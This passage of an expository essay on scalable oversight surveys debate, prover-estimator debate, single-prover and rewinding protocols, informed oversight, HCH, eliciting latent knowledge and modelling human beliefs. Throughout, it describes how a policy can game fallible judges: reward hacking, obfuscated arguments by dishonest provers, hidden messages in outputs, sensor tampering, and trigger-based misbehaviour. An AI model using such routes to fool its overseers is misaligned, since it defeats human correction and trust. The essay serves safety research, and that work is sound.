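Alex Turner, who suggested the perfect-labels experiment, doubts that training signals need to express what people want. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* criticises a strategy in which developers capture what they want in a scoring rule, train an AI on it, and get the AI to care only about scoring well. Turner compares reward to a chisel, which can shape a statue without looking like it. A trainer teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first reward it for lifting its front paws, even though that isn't the trainer's goal.

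Turner argues that an AI that cares about evaluations of how many diamonds a plan will produce doesn't care about diamonds, and has a reason to search for plans that the evaluator overrates. A true-value oracle doesn't overrate any plans, so this objection applies only when a developer uses a fallible judge or the AI can interfere with the scoring. Turner also cites people, whose brains contain reward circuits but who don't live mainly to activate them. For example, a soldier may throw himself on a grenade to save his friends. This shows that good values can develop without a reward that specifies them, but people also have inherited instincts and an upbringing that a neural network lacks.

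Turner counts the perfect-labels result as support for the chisel view because training strengthened both the answers and the reasoning behind them. But the model was trained to reproduce text that included this reasoning, so it isn't surprising that the reasoning became more common. The experiment doesn't show that rewarding an answer strengthens the hidden computation that produced it, because training might make the answer more likely by strengthening a different computation.

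Some results on shaping and reward variance support Turner's view, since inaccurate judges can sometimes train a policy faster than accurate ones. But to use a deliberately inaccurate signal safely, a developer would need to predict what it will teach the network, and Turner regards such prediction as the central unsolved problem. Until someone solves it, correct scores are the safer choice because they at least avoid directly rewarding bad outputs. In the late-2025 benchmark, reversing one verdict in ten was enough to make hacking advantageous.

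## Judges limited by computing time

In the late-2025 benchmark, the monitor's verdicts were accurate because the researchers had the real tests. A developer without those tests needs another definition of a correct verdict. For formally defined tasks, Shah suggests counting feedback as good if the judge notices every issue that somebody could credibly demonstrate to a polynomial-time verifier. This definition passes the "whatever it takes" test because it describes the verifier without mentioning the right answer.

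### Finding a fault and checking it

A program runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of its input. Sorting $n$ numbers by comparing every pair takes polynomial time, since it needs about $n^2$ steps. Trying every list of $n$ whole numbers between 0 and 255 does not, since it takes $2^{8n}$ runs and each additional number multiplies the work by 256. The definition concerns only growth, so a polynomial-time judge may still take too long on a particular job.

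Exhibiting an issue means giving the verifier a *witness*, which is evidence it can check quickly. For the sorting program that fails on one list, the witness is that list. The verifier runs the program on it and sees that the output is in the wrong order. Finding the list by trying lists at random, without reading the code, would take about $2^{63}$ runs, or about 290 years at a billion runs a second. "Credibly" means that the verifier doesn't have to trust whoever supplies the list, because if the accusation is false, the verifier will see the program sort the list correctly.

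Reading the code is often quicker than trying lists, but a hostile author can make it useless for finding a list the program fails to sort. Suppose the author chooses a list and stores its cryptographic hash (a scrambled fingerprint that is easy to compute and hard to reverse) in the program, which leaves any input with that hash unsorted. A reviewer may well reject such an odd line on sight, but would probably have to search all the lists to demonstrate a failure.

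Shah's standard is therefore more demanding than it looks. A feasible verifier can check a witness, but a judge that noticed every issue a witness could reveal would also have to find the witnesses. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a witness that a polynomial-time verifier can check. Deciding whether a program has a failing input is, in general, as hard as any problem in NP, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for problems that hard.

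It is also much easier to show that a program fails than to show that it never does, since no single list can establish the latter. A mathematical proof could, if the verifier can check it line by line. Without such a proof, the verifier can rely on an opponent who has every reason to find a bad list and doesn't produce one, but how reassuring this is depends on how capable the opponent is.

The standard covers less of the pension memo, because a critic can show that the memo misquotes a statistic or contradicts itself, but can't show that the reform will disappoint in 2060. A judge could therefore meet the standard perfectly and still approve a bad reform.

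### Debate over a long computation

*AI Safety via Debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposed training with an opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes the set-up as two powerful AI models, called provers, that hold opposing claims and each try to convince a weak verifier, who may be a human.

A debate can settle a dispute about a computation that the verifier could never run. Suppose two provers are asked how many of the $2^{64}$ lists the sorting program fails on, and one answers 1 and the other answers 0.

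1. The judge asks both provers how many failures there are in the first half of the lists.
2. If their answers differ, the judge keeps the first half. If they agree, they must disagree about the second half, because each prover's two halves have to add up to that prover's total, so the judge keeps the second half.
3. The judge repeats this with the half it kept. After 64 rounds, only one list is left.
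4. The judge runs the program on that list and sees which prover was wrong.

A prover that lies about the total also has to lie about one of the halves, then about one of the quarters, and so on down to a single list, though it can choose which list. The judge needs one run of the program and 64 comparisons instead of 18 quintillion runs. The same procedure can establish that the program fails on exactly one list, or on none, which no single witness could show.

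Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that DEBATE = PSPACE. *PSPACE* is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, since a computer can try every possible witness in turn and reuse the same memory.

Both directions of the result are fairly intuitive. A computation that uses $s$ bits of memory and eventually stops can take at most about $2^s$ steps, because returning to an earlier state would put it in an endless loop. The judge can therefore narrow a dispute to a single step in about $s$ rounds by asking, each round, what was in memory halfway through the part still in dispute. Conversely, a computer with modest memory can work out who would win a debate by going through every possible exchange, one at a time.

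The theorem assumes provers with unlimited computing power. In the example, the honest prover has to compute how many lists fail in each half, which takes 585 years unless it finds a shortcut. Debate also requires one prover to dispute the false claim. If both provers answer 0, perhaps because they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, there is no disagreement to narrow down.

Chen and colleagues point out that using debate in practice requires equally capable provers with the right incentives, one of whom must be truthful. Irving, Christiano and Amodei acknowledged that debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which may not hold in every setting. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, review some encouraging experiments in which human and AI judges were more accurate with debate than with a single AI adviser that argued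 for the wrong answer half the time.

### Why the human becomes a small oracle

Unlike running a sorting program, assessing a legal contract requires human judgement. Chen and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains a language model to write long contracts, where a contract is correct only if every passage is correct. Having a lawyer read an entire contract for each training label would cost too much.

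They model such a task as a computation with an oracle. An ordinary program $C$ goes through the contract $x$, sends a human many short questions (such as whether one clause contradicts another) and combines the answers into a verdict. If $O$ stands for the human's answers, the correct verdict is defined as $C^O(x)$, the result of running the whole procedure.

The oracle here only answers short questions about the contract, and a developer can hire a lawyer to answer them, whereas a true-value oracle would take in the whole contract and return its worth. The full procedure might ask the lawyer a million questions, so the aim is a verifier that asks a few dozen and still reaches the same verdict. Whether such a verifier exists is a mathematical question, and it may not.

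Nobody can write down the function a lawyer computes, so a proof that the method works has to hold whatever the answers are. Computer scientists call such a proof *relativising*. Chen and colleagues quote the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

This requirement rules out using the theorem IP = PSPACE. The theorem shows that, without an oracle, a single untrusted prover can convince a verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, so a second prover isn't needed. Its proof turns the computation into polynomials and evaluates them at points that don't correspond to any real input. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that the theorem still holds with an oracle if everyone can also query an extension of the oracle to such points. A programmer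 could compute that extension if the oracle were a database, but a lawyer acting as the oracle couldn't answer a question whose letters had been replaced by numbers that don't stand for any letter.

Debate avoids the difficulty because it doesn't require examining how the oracle works internally. The provers narrow their dispute to a single question, which the judge asks the lawyer.

### When the honest prover can't find the flaw

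Real AI models don't have unlimited computing power, so in 2024 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed *doubly-efficient debate*, in which the provers run in polynomial time and the verifier does far less work than they do. An honest prover can win by carrying out the procedure $C^O$ and reporting each step truthfully. This suits tasks where an AI can feasibly carry out the full procedure but doing so would take too much of a human's time.

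It doesn't help when the honest prover can't find the mistake in an argument. A dishonest prover can exploit this by making an argument whose flaw is extremely hard to locate. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the sorting program with the hidden trigger never fails. It divides the $2^{64}$ lists into $2^{20}$ blocks (about a million) and asserts that the program sorts every list in each block. One of these assertions is false. The honest prover has seen the suspicious line and doubts the claim, but to win by halving, it must know at each step which half contains the bad block. If it guesses every time, it reaches the bad block in about one debate in a million. In the others, the judge examines a block with no errors, and the dishonest prover wins. The dishonest prover doesn't need to know where the flaw is either.

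Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed this problem in 2025 with *prover-estimator debate*. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) places it between doubly-efficient debate and the later single-prover methods. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then picks one of these claims, argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. The estimator no longer has to identify which smaller claim is false, because it can express its doubt by giving all of them slightly lower probabilities.

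The guarantee requires the argument to be stable, which means small changes in the steps' probabilities must not greatly change the conclusion's probability. The argument with a million blocks isn't stable. If each block independently has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a failure, every block looks almost certain to be fine, yet the chance that all of them are fine is only about 37%.

### One prover and no truthful opponent

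Chen and colleagues ask whether a single prover can be enough even when the task involves an oracle. Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan had already proved that one prover isn't enough for arbitrary tasks. Suppose a procedure asks a lawyer a million questions and reports whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. One false answer reverses the result, so a verifier facing a single dishonest prover would have to check all million. The judge in a debate wouldn't have to, because the honest prover could lead the judge to the false answer.

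They therefore restrict the task to *robust* computations, whose output stays the same if a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong. Let the procedure ask $\ell$ questions, let $w$ be a list of claimed answers, and let $q_j(w)$ be the $j$th question the procedure asks if it receives those answers. (Later questions may depend on earlier answers.) In the version that Guan and colleagues use, the computation is $\varepsilon$-robust on input $x$ if

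$$\#\{\,j : w_j \neq O(q_j(w))\,\} \le \varepsilon \ell \quad\text{implies}\quad C(x,w) = C^O(x),$$

where $C(x,w)$ is the output with the claimed answers in place of the real ones.

A prover defending a false output must then give false answers to more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the questions, so random checks will soon find one. If $\varepsilon$ is 10%, the chance that 66 random checks find no false answer is below one in a thousand, whether the procedure has ten thousand questions or ten billion. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made the same calculation for a person watching sampled runs in a simulator.

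The verifier must also make sure that the claimed answers lead to the claimed output, and that the prover can't change its answers once it knows which ones the verifier will check. In one of Chen and colleagues' protocols, the prover first records every question and answer and sends the verifier a short hash of the record. It then uses an established cryptographic method to prove that the record behind the hash produces the claimed output, without sending the record. Finally, the verifier picks $2/\varepsilon$ entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and asks the oracle those questions. If the prover changed an entry after sending the hash, the entry would no longer match the hash. A lying prover passes the random checks with probability at most about 14%, and repeating the procedure reduces this further.

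This protocol is secure only against provers that can't break the hash. Chen and colleagues also give a version that works against provers with unlimited computing power, but the verifier's workload then grows with the size of the computation.

Chen and colleagues need only one oracle query when the oracle is a polynomial of low degree. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so if the prover's record of the answers contains any error, it is wrong at almost every point, and checking one random point will nearly always reveal this. A database can be converted into such a polynomial. Chen and colleagues see the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn, but they don't claim that human judgement is one of them.

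### Asking the same model again

Guan and colleagues replace the hash with *rewinding*, which a developer can do to an AI model but not to an outside contractor. The developer saves the model's complete state, asks it a question, then restores the saved state and asks a different question. The model has no memory of the first question when it answers the second, so it can't adjust the second answer to fit the first.

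In their protocol, the prover works through the whole computation and fixes an encoded record of it, but doesn't send the record. To read an entry, the verifier rewinds the prover to the moment when it fixed the record and asks for that entry. The verifier uses some of these readings to check that the record leads to the claimed output, and compares a random sample of the answers with the oracle. The protocol uses no cryptography, and its guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. After a one-time preparation step, the verifier's running time depends almost entirely on the length of the input and output and on the robustness of the computation.

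The prover must not be able to store anything outside the saved state. If a model can write to a file, a website or another model's memory, it can store information about earlier questions there, and the guarantee fails.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on pictures of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small classifier that was given only six bright pixels of a picture and was correct about 59% of the time. The full computation ran it on many random sets of six pixels and took a majority vote on whether the picture showed a given digit. They ran this on up to 50 pictures at each size, and the table gives median results.

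| Questions in the full computation | Questions the verifier asked | Verifier's time, as a multiple of running the computation directly | Prover's time, on the same scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{8}$ (256) | 76 | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| $2^{16}$ (65,536) | 76 | 46 | 117 |
| $2^{22}$ (4.2 million) | 76 | 1.17 | 61 |
| $2^{26}$ (67 million) | 80 | 0.12 | 59 |

The verifier asked roughly 76 questions at every size because the robustness stayed at around 31%. At that level, 77 random checks would miss every lie with a probability of about 4 in 10 trillion. The times are less informative because the researchers had computed the classifier's answers in advance, so each question took a fraction of a nanosecond. If a question required a person or a large model, asking 76 instead of 67 million would save far more time.

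The experiment doesn't show that anyone needs the protocol, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge. A verifier could estimate a majority vote without a prover by querying the classifier on a similar number of random pixel sets. The protocol is useful for computations that process the answers further or choose later queries based on earlier ones, and the experiment did neither. Guan and colleagues also chose pictures for which the vote was correct and fairly robust.

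### What the guarantees leave out

These results are not vacuous by definition, because a time-limited judge can fail to reach the right verdict, as the odd-or-even example shows for some tasks. But each result depends on an assumption that a developer would have to check. Debate needs a truthful prover, and the single-prover methods for human judgement need a robust task.

Robustness is a serious restriction. If a contract is correct only when every clause is sound, as in Chen and colleagues' example, one lie can hide a bad clause. Random checks work well only if the contract has many faults. If just one of 1,000 clauses is bad, a verifier would have to check 999 to have a 99.9% chance of finding it.

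Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy, such as taking the majority answer from several people, could make many tasks robust. This helps with scattered mistakes but not with a prover that concentrates its lies. If five lawyers answer the question about each clause, the prover needs three lies among 5,000 answers, a smaller share than one in 1,000. The verifier would have to check about 4,500 answers for the same 99.9% chance of catching one. A better form of redundancy might help, and the paper lists this as an open problem. The claim that the sorting program never fails isn't robust either, since one false answer among those about $2^{64}$ lists reverses it.

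The small judgements also have to be reliable. Zhang and colleagues point out that the formal work on debate and single-prover proofs treats the human's answers as correct by definition. Guan and colleagues use a definition in which an oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, but people sometimes give different answers. If a reviewer did so 1% of the time, and the verifier rejected after any mismatch, as Guan and colleagues' verifier does, an honest prover would pass 76 checks only about 47% of the time. In the digit experiment, a more tolerant verifier could have solved this, because a false claim would cause more than 20 mismatches on average and an honest claim would cause fewer than one. With a less robust task, it would be harder to distinguish false claims from reviewers' mistakes.

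Zhang and colleagues build human error into their model. Their reviewer accepts a claim once it passes enough checks and rejects it if it fails one. They bound the chance that the reviewer ever accepts a false claim, whatever the AI does, given a limit on how often a check passes one. Each extra check lowers that chance but also makes it more likely that a true claim is rejected. Splitting a review into small checks therefore helps only if each check becomes sufficiently easier, which doesn't always happen. They cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw one step of an argument. Opinions on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

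If all reviewers make the same mistake, the protocols can't reveal it, because the reviewers' shared answer counts as correct by definition. For example, if most of the digit classifier's answers about a picture had been wrong, the protocol would have confirmed the wrong digit.

For the pension memo, nobody has the procedure $C$ to begin with. A ministry could write one that checks the figures, compares the reform with similar ones abroad and asks an economist about each causal step. If that procedure were robust, a verifier could confirm with little computation that it approves the memo. But none of these theorems establishes whether the procedure approves only good reforms. Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify a task when the verifier has no description of the computation, and they note that this is the situation when people train an AI to do something they can't do themselves.

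### Which complexity assumptions survived autumn 2026

The gap between finding a fault and checking it rests on unproved conjectures, and AI systems refuted one of these in October 2026. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* concerned 3-SAT, the problem of whether $n$ true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. A programmer can translate the question of whether any list breaks a sorting program into this form. The hypothesis held that there is some constant $\varepsilon$ above zero for which no method solves 3-SAT in $2^{\varepsilon n}$ steps. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic found methods that take

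$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps, which eventually beats every such bound.

The improvement is very small. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) point to an older conjecture that is still plausible, the Satisfiability Hypothesis from 1990, in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. It rules out only methods that take $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps, for any fixed $\varepsilon$ above zero. They show that many results that relied on the refuted hypothesis still hold under the older one, with slightly weaker exponents.

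The new method makes no practical difference to checking programs either. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that algorithms of this type bring no gain on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about $2^{6000}$ variables. The observable universe contains only about $2^{266}$ atoms. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, told The Standard in the interview *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that almost nobody would notice any immediate consequences.

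A proof that P = NP would matter much more. P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, so if P equalled NP, a polynomial-time method could find any fault that has a witness. If that method were also fast in practice, a judge could meet Shah's standard for the sorting program without an opponent. Whether P equals NP is still an open question. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that these proofs don't settle the original question, but reports that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson now feels for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far off.

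DEBATE = PSPACE and the guarantee for rewinding don't depend on any of these conjectures. Chen and colleagues' most efficient protocols assume, without proof, that certain hash functions can't be broken and, for low-degree oracles, that a certain lattice problem is hard. Guan and colleagues regard the recent discoveries as a reason to question such assumptions. They cite an algorithm, built on the 3-SAT results, that solves the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem in subexponential time. Much of today's public-key cryptography relies on that problem being hard.

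## Judges limited by what they can know

Even with more computing time, a judge can't know how a pension reform will have turned out by 2060. But the model that wrote a memo about the reform doesn't know either, so the outcome can't have influenced its advice. In 2016 Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of the debate method, argued under the heading of "adequate oversight" that a judge therefore needs to know only what the model knows about its own output, rather than the output's true value.

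### Why the policy's own knowledge is enough

Let $U(y)$ be the true value of output $y$, $A$ the information the policy has when it chooses, and $J$ the judge's information. The judge's score is its best estimate, $\mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid J]$. If $J$ includes everything in $A$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid J]\;\big|\;A\,\big] = \mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid A].$$

The left side is the score the policy expects for $y$, and the right side is the policy's best estimate of how good $y$ is. The two are equal for every output, so a policy that picks the output with the highest expected score also picks the one it estimates to be best. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016), an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, calls such a score an efficient estimate relative to the policy, which roughly means that the policy can't predict whether the score is too high or too low.

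This example uses invented numbers to show what happens when the judge knows less. A policy can submit one of two sorting programs. One is slow, always correct and worth 6. The other is fast, but a hidden trigger makes it leave one list unsorted. It is worth 10 if no attacker uses the trigger and −40 if one does, and the chance of an attack is 20%. The policy and the informed judge both know about the trigger. The uninformed judge knows only that 2% of fast programs have a flaw like this.

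| Judge | Slow program | Fast program with the trigger | Program the policy expects to score higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-value oracle | 6 | 10 or −40, averaging 0 | Slow |
| Informed judge | 6 | 0 | Slow |
| Uninformed judge | 6 | 9.8 | Fast |

The policy can't predict whether an attack will come, so the oracle and the informed judge give it the same incentive to choose the slow, sound program. The informed judge's scores are less noisy, because the oracle scores the flawed program above the sound one in the four cases out of five without an attack.

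Over many programs, though, a policy can learn things from an oracle's scores that it can't learn from an informed judge's. If attackers turned out to target only banks, the policy could learn this even though neither it nor any human judge had known it before.

The equation also assumes that the judge draws the right conclusions from its information. A judge that knew about the trigger but put the chance of an attack at 1% would give the flawed program 9.5.

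### Considerations the judge never thought of

If the policy had only the information in its instructions and source documents, a developer could inform the judge by giving it the same material. Informing the judge becomes harder when the policy also draws its own conclusions. jessicat gives examples in which even a judge smarter than the policy lacks information the policy has.

In one example, the policy has to fill in part of a Sudoku grid so that it fits some complete solution. It solves the whole puzzle and submits a few squares. The judge can solve the puzzle too, but most of the solutions it finds don't match those squares, so it can't tell whether they are right. In another example, the policy has to produce pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. The judge can't detect such messages, so it has to give every cat picture the same score, which is either high enough to reward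 pictures with messages or too low to reward clean ones.

The Sudoku case is easy to fix because the policy can output the rest of its grid as a witness, but no such witness can show that a picture contains no message.

The uninformed judge has the same trouble with fast programs. If a share $q$ of them contain a trigger, its best estimate of any fast program's value is $10 - 10q$. Flawed programs may be easier to write than sound ones, and if so, training will increase $q$. Once $q$ passes 40%, a judge that tracks $q$ will always prefer the slow program, and the policy will get no credit for writing a sound fast program worth 10.

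Christiano argues that if the judge gave a low score to anything it didn't understand, the policy would avoid some actions that work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and would lose out to less careful competitors. Actions also don't divide neatly into those a judge understands and those it doesn't, since almost any action has some consequences the judge can foresee and others it can't. The policy may also have learned patterns from a huge amount of training data that the judge could look through but not use as well.

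Another suggestion is to add a bonus to the judge's score when the policy gives an informative explanation. William Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that this becomes a problem when a good explanation would lower the score. In the example, admitting to the trigger lowers the policy's score by 9.8 points. With a bonus of 4, the slow program with a full explanation (6 + 4) would beat the flawed one with none (9.8). But the judge has to be able to tell whether an explanation is complete. A policy that explained everything except the trigger might collect nearly the whole bonus, and the flawed program would again score higher than the slow one.

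The judge could instead inspect the policy's thinking directly. As jessicat notes, that requires the judge to understand something about how the policy's mind is built.

### A judge with unlimited helpers

Christiano's own plan for informing the judge is *iterated amplification*, in which a human answers a hard question by splitting it into parts and delegating them to trained assistants. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, also by Saunders, considers an overseer who can delegate to copies of themselves, to work out what such a judge could achieve. If the copies can also delegate, the result is an idealised hierarchy called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH".

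Would HCH know everything that a policy knows? That depends on what "know" means, and Christiano proposes a definition in *Towards formalizing universality*. It would be too strict to require the judge to be more accurate than the policy on every question, because even true information sometimes misleads. (Hearing that a program passed a million tests makes us more confident in it, including when it fails on one list.) Christiano uses trust instead. Take an observer with beliefs $\mathbb{E}$. For that observer, the judge's beliefs $\mathbb{E}^1$ *dominate* the policy's beliefs $\mathbb{E}^2$ if

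$$\mathbb{E}\big[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1,\mathbb{E}^2)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}^1[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1,\mathbb{E}^2)\big]$$

for every bounded quantity $X$ and every suitably simple fact $\Phi$ about the two sets of beliefs. In other words, whatever the observer learns about what the judge and the policy believe, the observer's best guess is still the judge's answer. The uninformed judge of sorting programs fails this test. If we heard that the policy was certain of a flaw and the judge put the chance at 2%, we would side with the policy.

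The definition also has to cover beliefs that a policy has but doesn't report. Christiano therefore counts any reasonable way of attributing beliefs to a computation, such as inferring from a chess program's moves how it evaluates the position. An attribution is unreasonable if the difficult reasoning happens in the attribution rather than in the computation. For example, a program that answers "yes" to everything doesn't know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true. Christiano calls this the least formal part of the definition.

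This condition compares the judge's beliefs with the policy's, not with the correct answer, so meeting it doesn't make a judge right by definition. Whether a judge meets it depends on who is observing. Christiano notes that a debate judged by Alice couldn't meet it from his standpoint unless he believed that Alice knew everything he knew. An observer may also trust a judge who has been won over by a persuasive but bad argument.

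Even a judge who knows everything the policy knows can miss a danger that the policy isn't aware of yet. Suppose a policy will behave well until somebody factors a particular huge number, and will then act against its users. During training it may have no plan to do this, in which case the judge has nothing to find.

No known procedure is guaranteed to produce a judge that meets the condition. Christiano lists several candidates, including debates in which the debaters train alongside the policy and share its internal workings. He considers none plausible without a further mechanism.

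Instructing every human in HCH to answer only simple arithmetic questions would also make it safe, but it would then be useless for judging sorting programs or pension memos. A claim that HCH is safe therefore has little content unless it also specifies what HCH can do. Some defenders reply that the claim concerns a particular hierarchy, made up of real people with careful instructions, which they say is more likely to fall short in ability than in safety. But if it does fall short in ability, it may not know as much as the policy it is judging.

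Christiano's proposals for protecting the hierarchy involve a less extreme version of the same trade-off. A misleading argument or a piece of blackmail could corrupt one human, who might pass it on to the others. Christiano suggests limiting each person to a small set of possible inputs, so that someone could check how people respond to them. Saunders reports in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* his guess that a set of $10^8$ inputs would probably be safe and one of $10^{30}$ probably wouldn't. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the smaller set allows phrases of two words and the larger allows phrases of about seven. Nobody in such a hierarchy could read even a paragraph of the pension memo. Any knowledge that an economist can use only with the full text would be lost, and Christiano acknowledges that this conflicts with his definition.

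### Asking the model what it knows

If the judge can't work out what the policy knows, perhaps the policy can be made to report it. In a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) call the problem of getting it to do so eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. The AI then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. But some sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video still looks fine. The predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, or it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show. They aim to train a second component, the *reporter*, to read the predictor's internal state and truthfully answer questions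 such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

The obvious method is to train the reporter on cases so simple that people are sure of the answer. At least two very different reporters would do perfectly:

- The *direct translator* converts what the predictor represents into human terms and reports it.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and reports that.

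On the simple cases, people believe the truth, so the direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers. When a clever plan makes the camera show a diamond that is no longer there, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. Christiano and colleagues don't predict which one training would produce, but they argue that the scores don't favour the direct translator.

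Suppose the training set has 1,000 questions. If every human label is right, both reporters score 1,000. If people were fooled on ten of the questions, the human simulator still scores 1,000, because it copies their mistakes, while the direct translator scores 990. Careful human labelling can therefore let the direct translator tie with the human simulator, but not beat it. If an oracle labelled those ten questions instead, the direct translator would score 1,000 and the human simulator 990. The oracle's labels would be highly informative here because they include cases that people get wrong.

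Christiano and colleagues look for practical substitutes for those ten labels. One is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool a second person, and then label the result truthfully. This catches a reporter that imitates the second person, but not one that gives the answer a more thorough human would have reached. Another is to have AI assistants teach people more about the world. That may take far more computation than training the predictor did, so the predictor could still contain information that nobody had learned. A third is to have people adopt whatever model of the world predicts the videos best, but that model might have no concept corresponding to "diamond".

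They reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails. This standard is very demanding, and a method that fails it could still work on the models developers actually build.

Other proposals try to penalise the human simulator directly. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, for example when the predictor's internal state changes. The human simulator can still earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers. It randomly picks one of the situations a person would consider possible given the video and answers as if that one were real, so its answers vary a great deal without being any more honest.

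Researchers have had some success reading a model's knowledge from its internal activity. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites a detector that was at least 95% accurate in conversations where the model had an incentive to lie. But researchers trained such detectors on questions whose answers people knew, and nobody knows how well they work on questions too hard for people. Methods that use no human labels may pick out features other than truth. One looked for a feature of the model's activity that was consistent in the way truth is, so that a statement and its negation never both counted as true. Later work found that arbitrary features could be just as consistent.

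### Is a human who understood everything an oracle?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* turns the idea of an informed judge into a principle. Under this principle, misalignment is ruled out if people know everything the system "knew" when it produced an output and always endorse its outputs correctly. The first condition is about information, but the second assumes that the judge reaches the right verdict, which is also the fault with "ideal conditions" in Wright's example.

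The standard described earlier, a human who understands all the system's reasons and can reflect without limit, is Google DeepMind's goal for *amplified oversight*, which means using AI to help people judge AI. The standard doesn't include the word "correctly", and a human who met it still wouldn't be a true-value oracle. If a system designed a new compound without realising that it would be destructive, this person might also miss the danger and approve it.

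This person is still far from feasible, and not only because of the unlimited reflection. The system's reasons include any factor that could in principle be predicted from its internal activity, even one it can't put into words. Google DeepMind compares such unspoken factors to a person's unconscious biases. Some reasons may have no short explanation. If a policy favours a pension reform because of thousands of weak correlations in its training data, it isn't clear what a human would have to learn to understand that.

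The standard is a more useful target for feasible judges than true value, because researchers can create a gap in knowledge and measure how well a method closes it. In some experiments, an AI reads a whole text while the judge sees only short quotations from it, so the researchers know exactly what the judge is missing. But the judge can still reason as well as before, whereas people judging a far more capable AI might also be worse at reasoning than it is and easily swayed by its arguments. Researchers can imitate a gap in reasoning by using a weaker model as the judge, but that judge may follow the arguments so poorly that its verdicts are mostly noise.

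### Correcting for what the judge believed

We can still learn what a judge values from mistaken scores if we know what the judge believed. In an early experiment, people watched a video of a simulated robot hand and approved of what it did because they thought it had grasped a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. If we know they believed this, we can conclude that they want the ball grasped, and reward grasping from then on.

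Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out when this is possible. They describe a course of behaviour $\xi$ by a list of features, $\lambda(\xi)$, such as how many vulnerabilities a piece of code contains. The human attaches a value to each feature, and $R$ is the list of those values. The true return is the sum of the features weighted by their values:

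$$G(\xi) = \langle \lambda(\xi), R\rangle.$$

The human sees an observation $o$ and forms a belief $\epsilon(o)$ about the features, which may be wrong. Their feedback is $\langle \epsilon(o), R\rangle$, the return computed from the believed features instead of the real features $\lambda(\xi)$. If we know $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$, we can recover the true return whenever every possible $\lambda(\xi)$ is a weighted sum of the human's beliefs $\epsilon(o)$. This condition is also necessary when we have no prior knowledge of $R$.

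In one of their examples, a reviewer misses a vulnerability in a block of code. If the reviewer never notices a vulnerability in any block, the feedback contains no information about how much they dislike vulnerabilities, so it is compatible even with a return function that rewards vulnerabilities. Adding a single block in which the reviewer does notice one solves the problem.

Suppose the reviewer gives 3 to a valid block that they wrongly believe is safe, and −5 to a similar one in which they spot a vulnerability. A vulnerability therefore lowers their score by 8, so we can correct the first block's score to −5, which is what they would have given it had they known about the vulnerability.

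The correction depends on somebody else knowing that the first block is unsafe. A model of the reviewer's beliefs can show what the reviewer cares about, but not where the vulnerability is. That information has to come from $\lambda$. We may have to read $\lambda$ from an AI's internal representations, which brings back the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

Lang and Forré also identify a version of their method that would be vacuous. We could always describe behaviour with a single feature called "goodness" and treat the human's belief as how much goodness they think they see. The equations would hold, but we would need to know the true return already to know $\lambda$. The method is useful only if the features are easier to identify than the true return.

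Nobody has a full list of the features that people care about, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement. A substitute model of the reviewer's beliefs is enough if it can reproduce every combination of true return and feedback that the real one could and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

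### How much oversight is enough?

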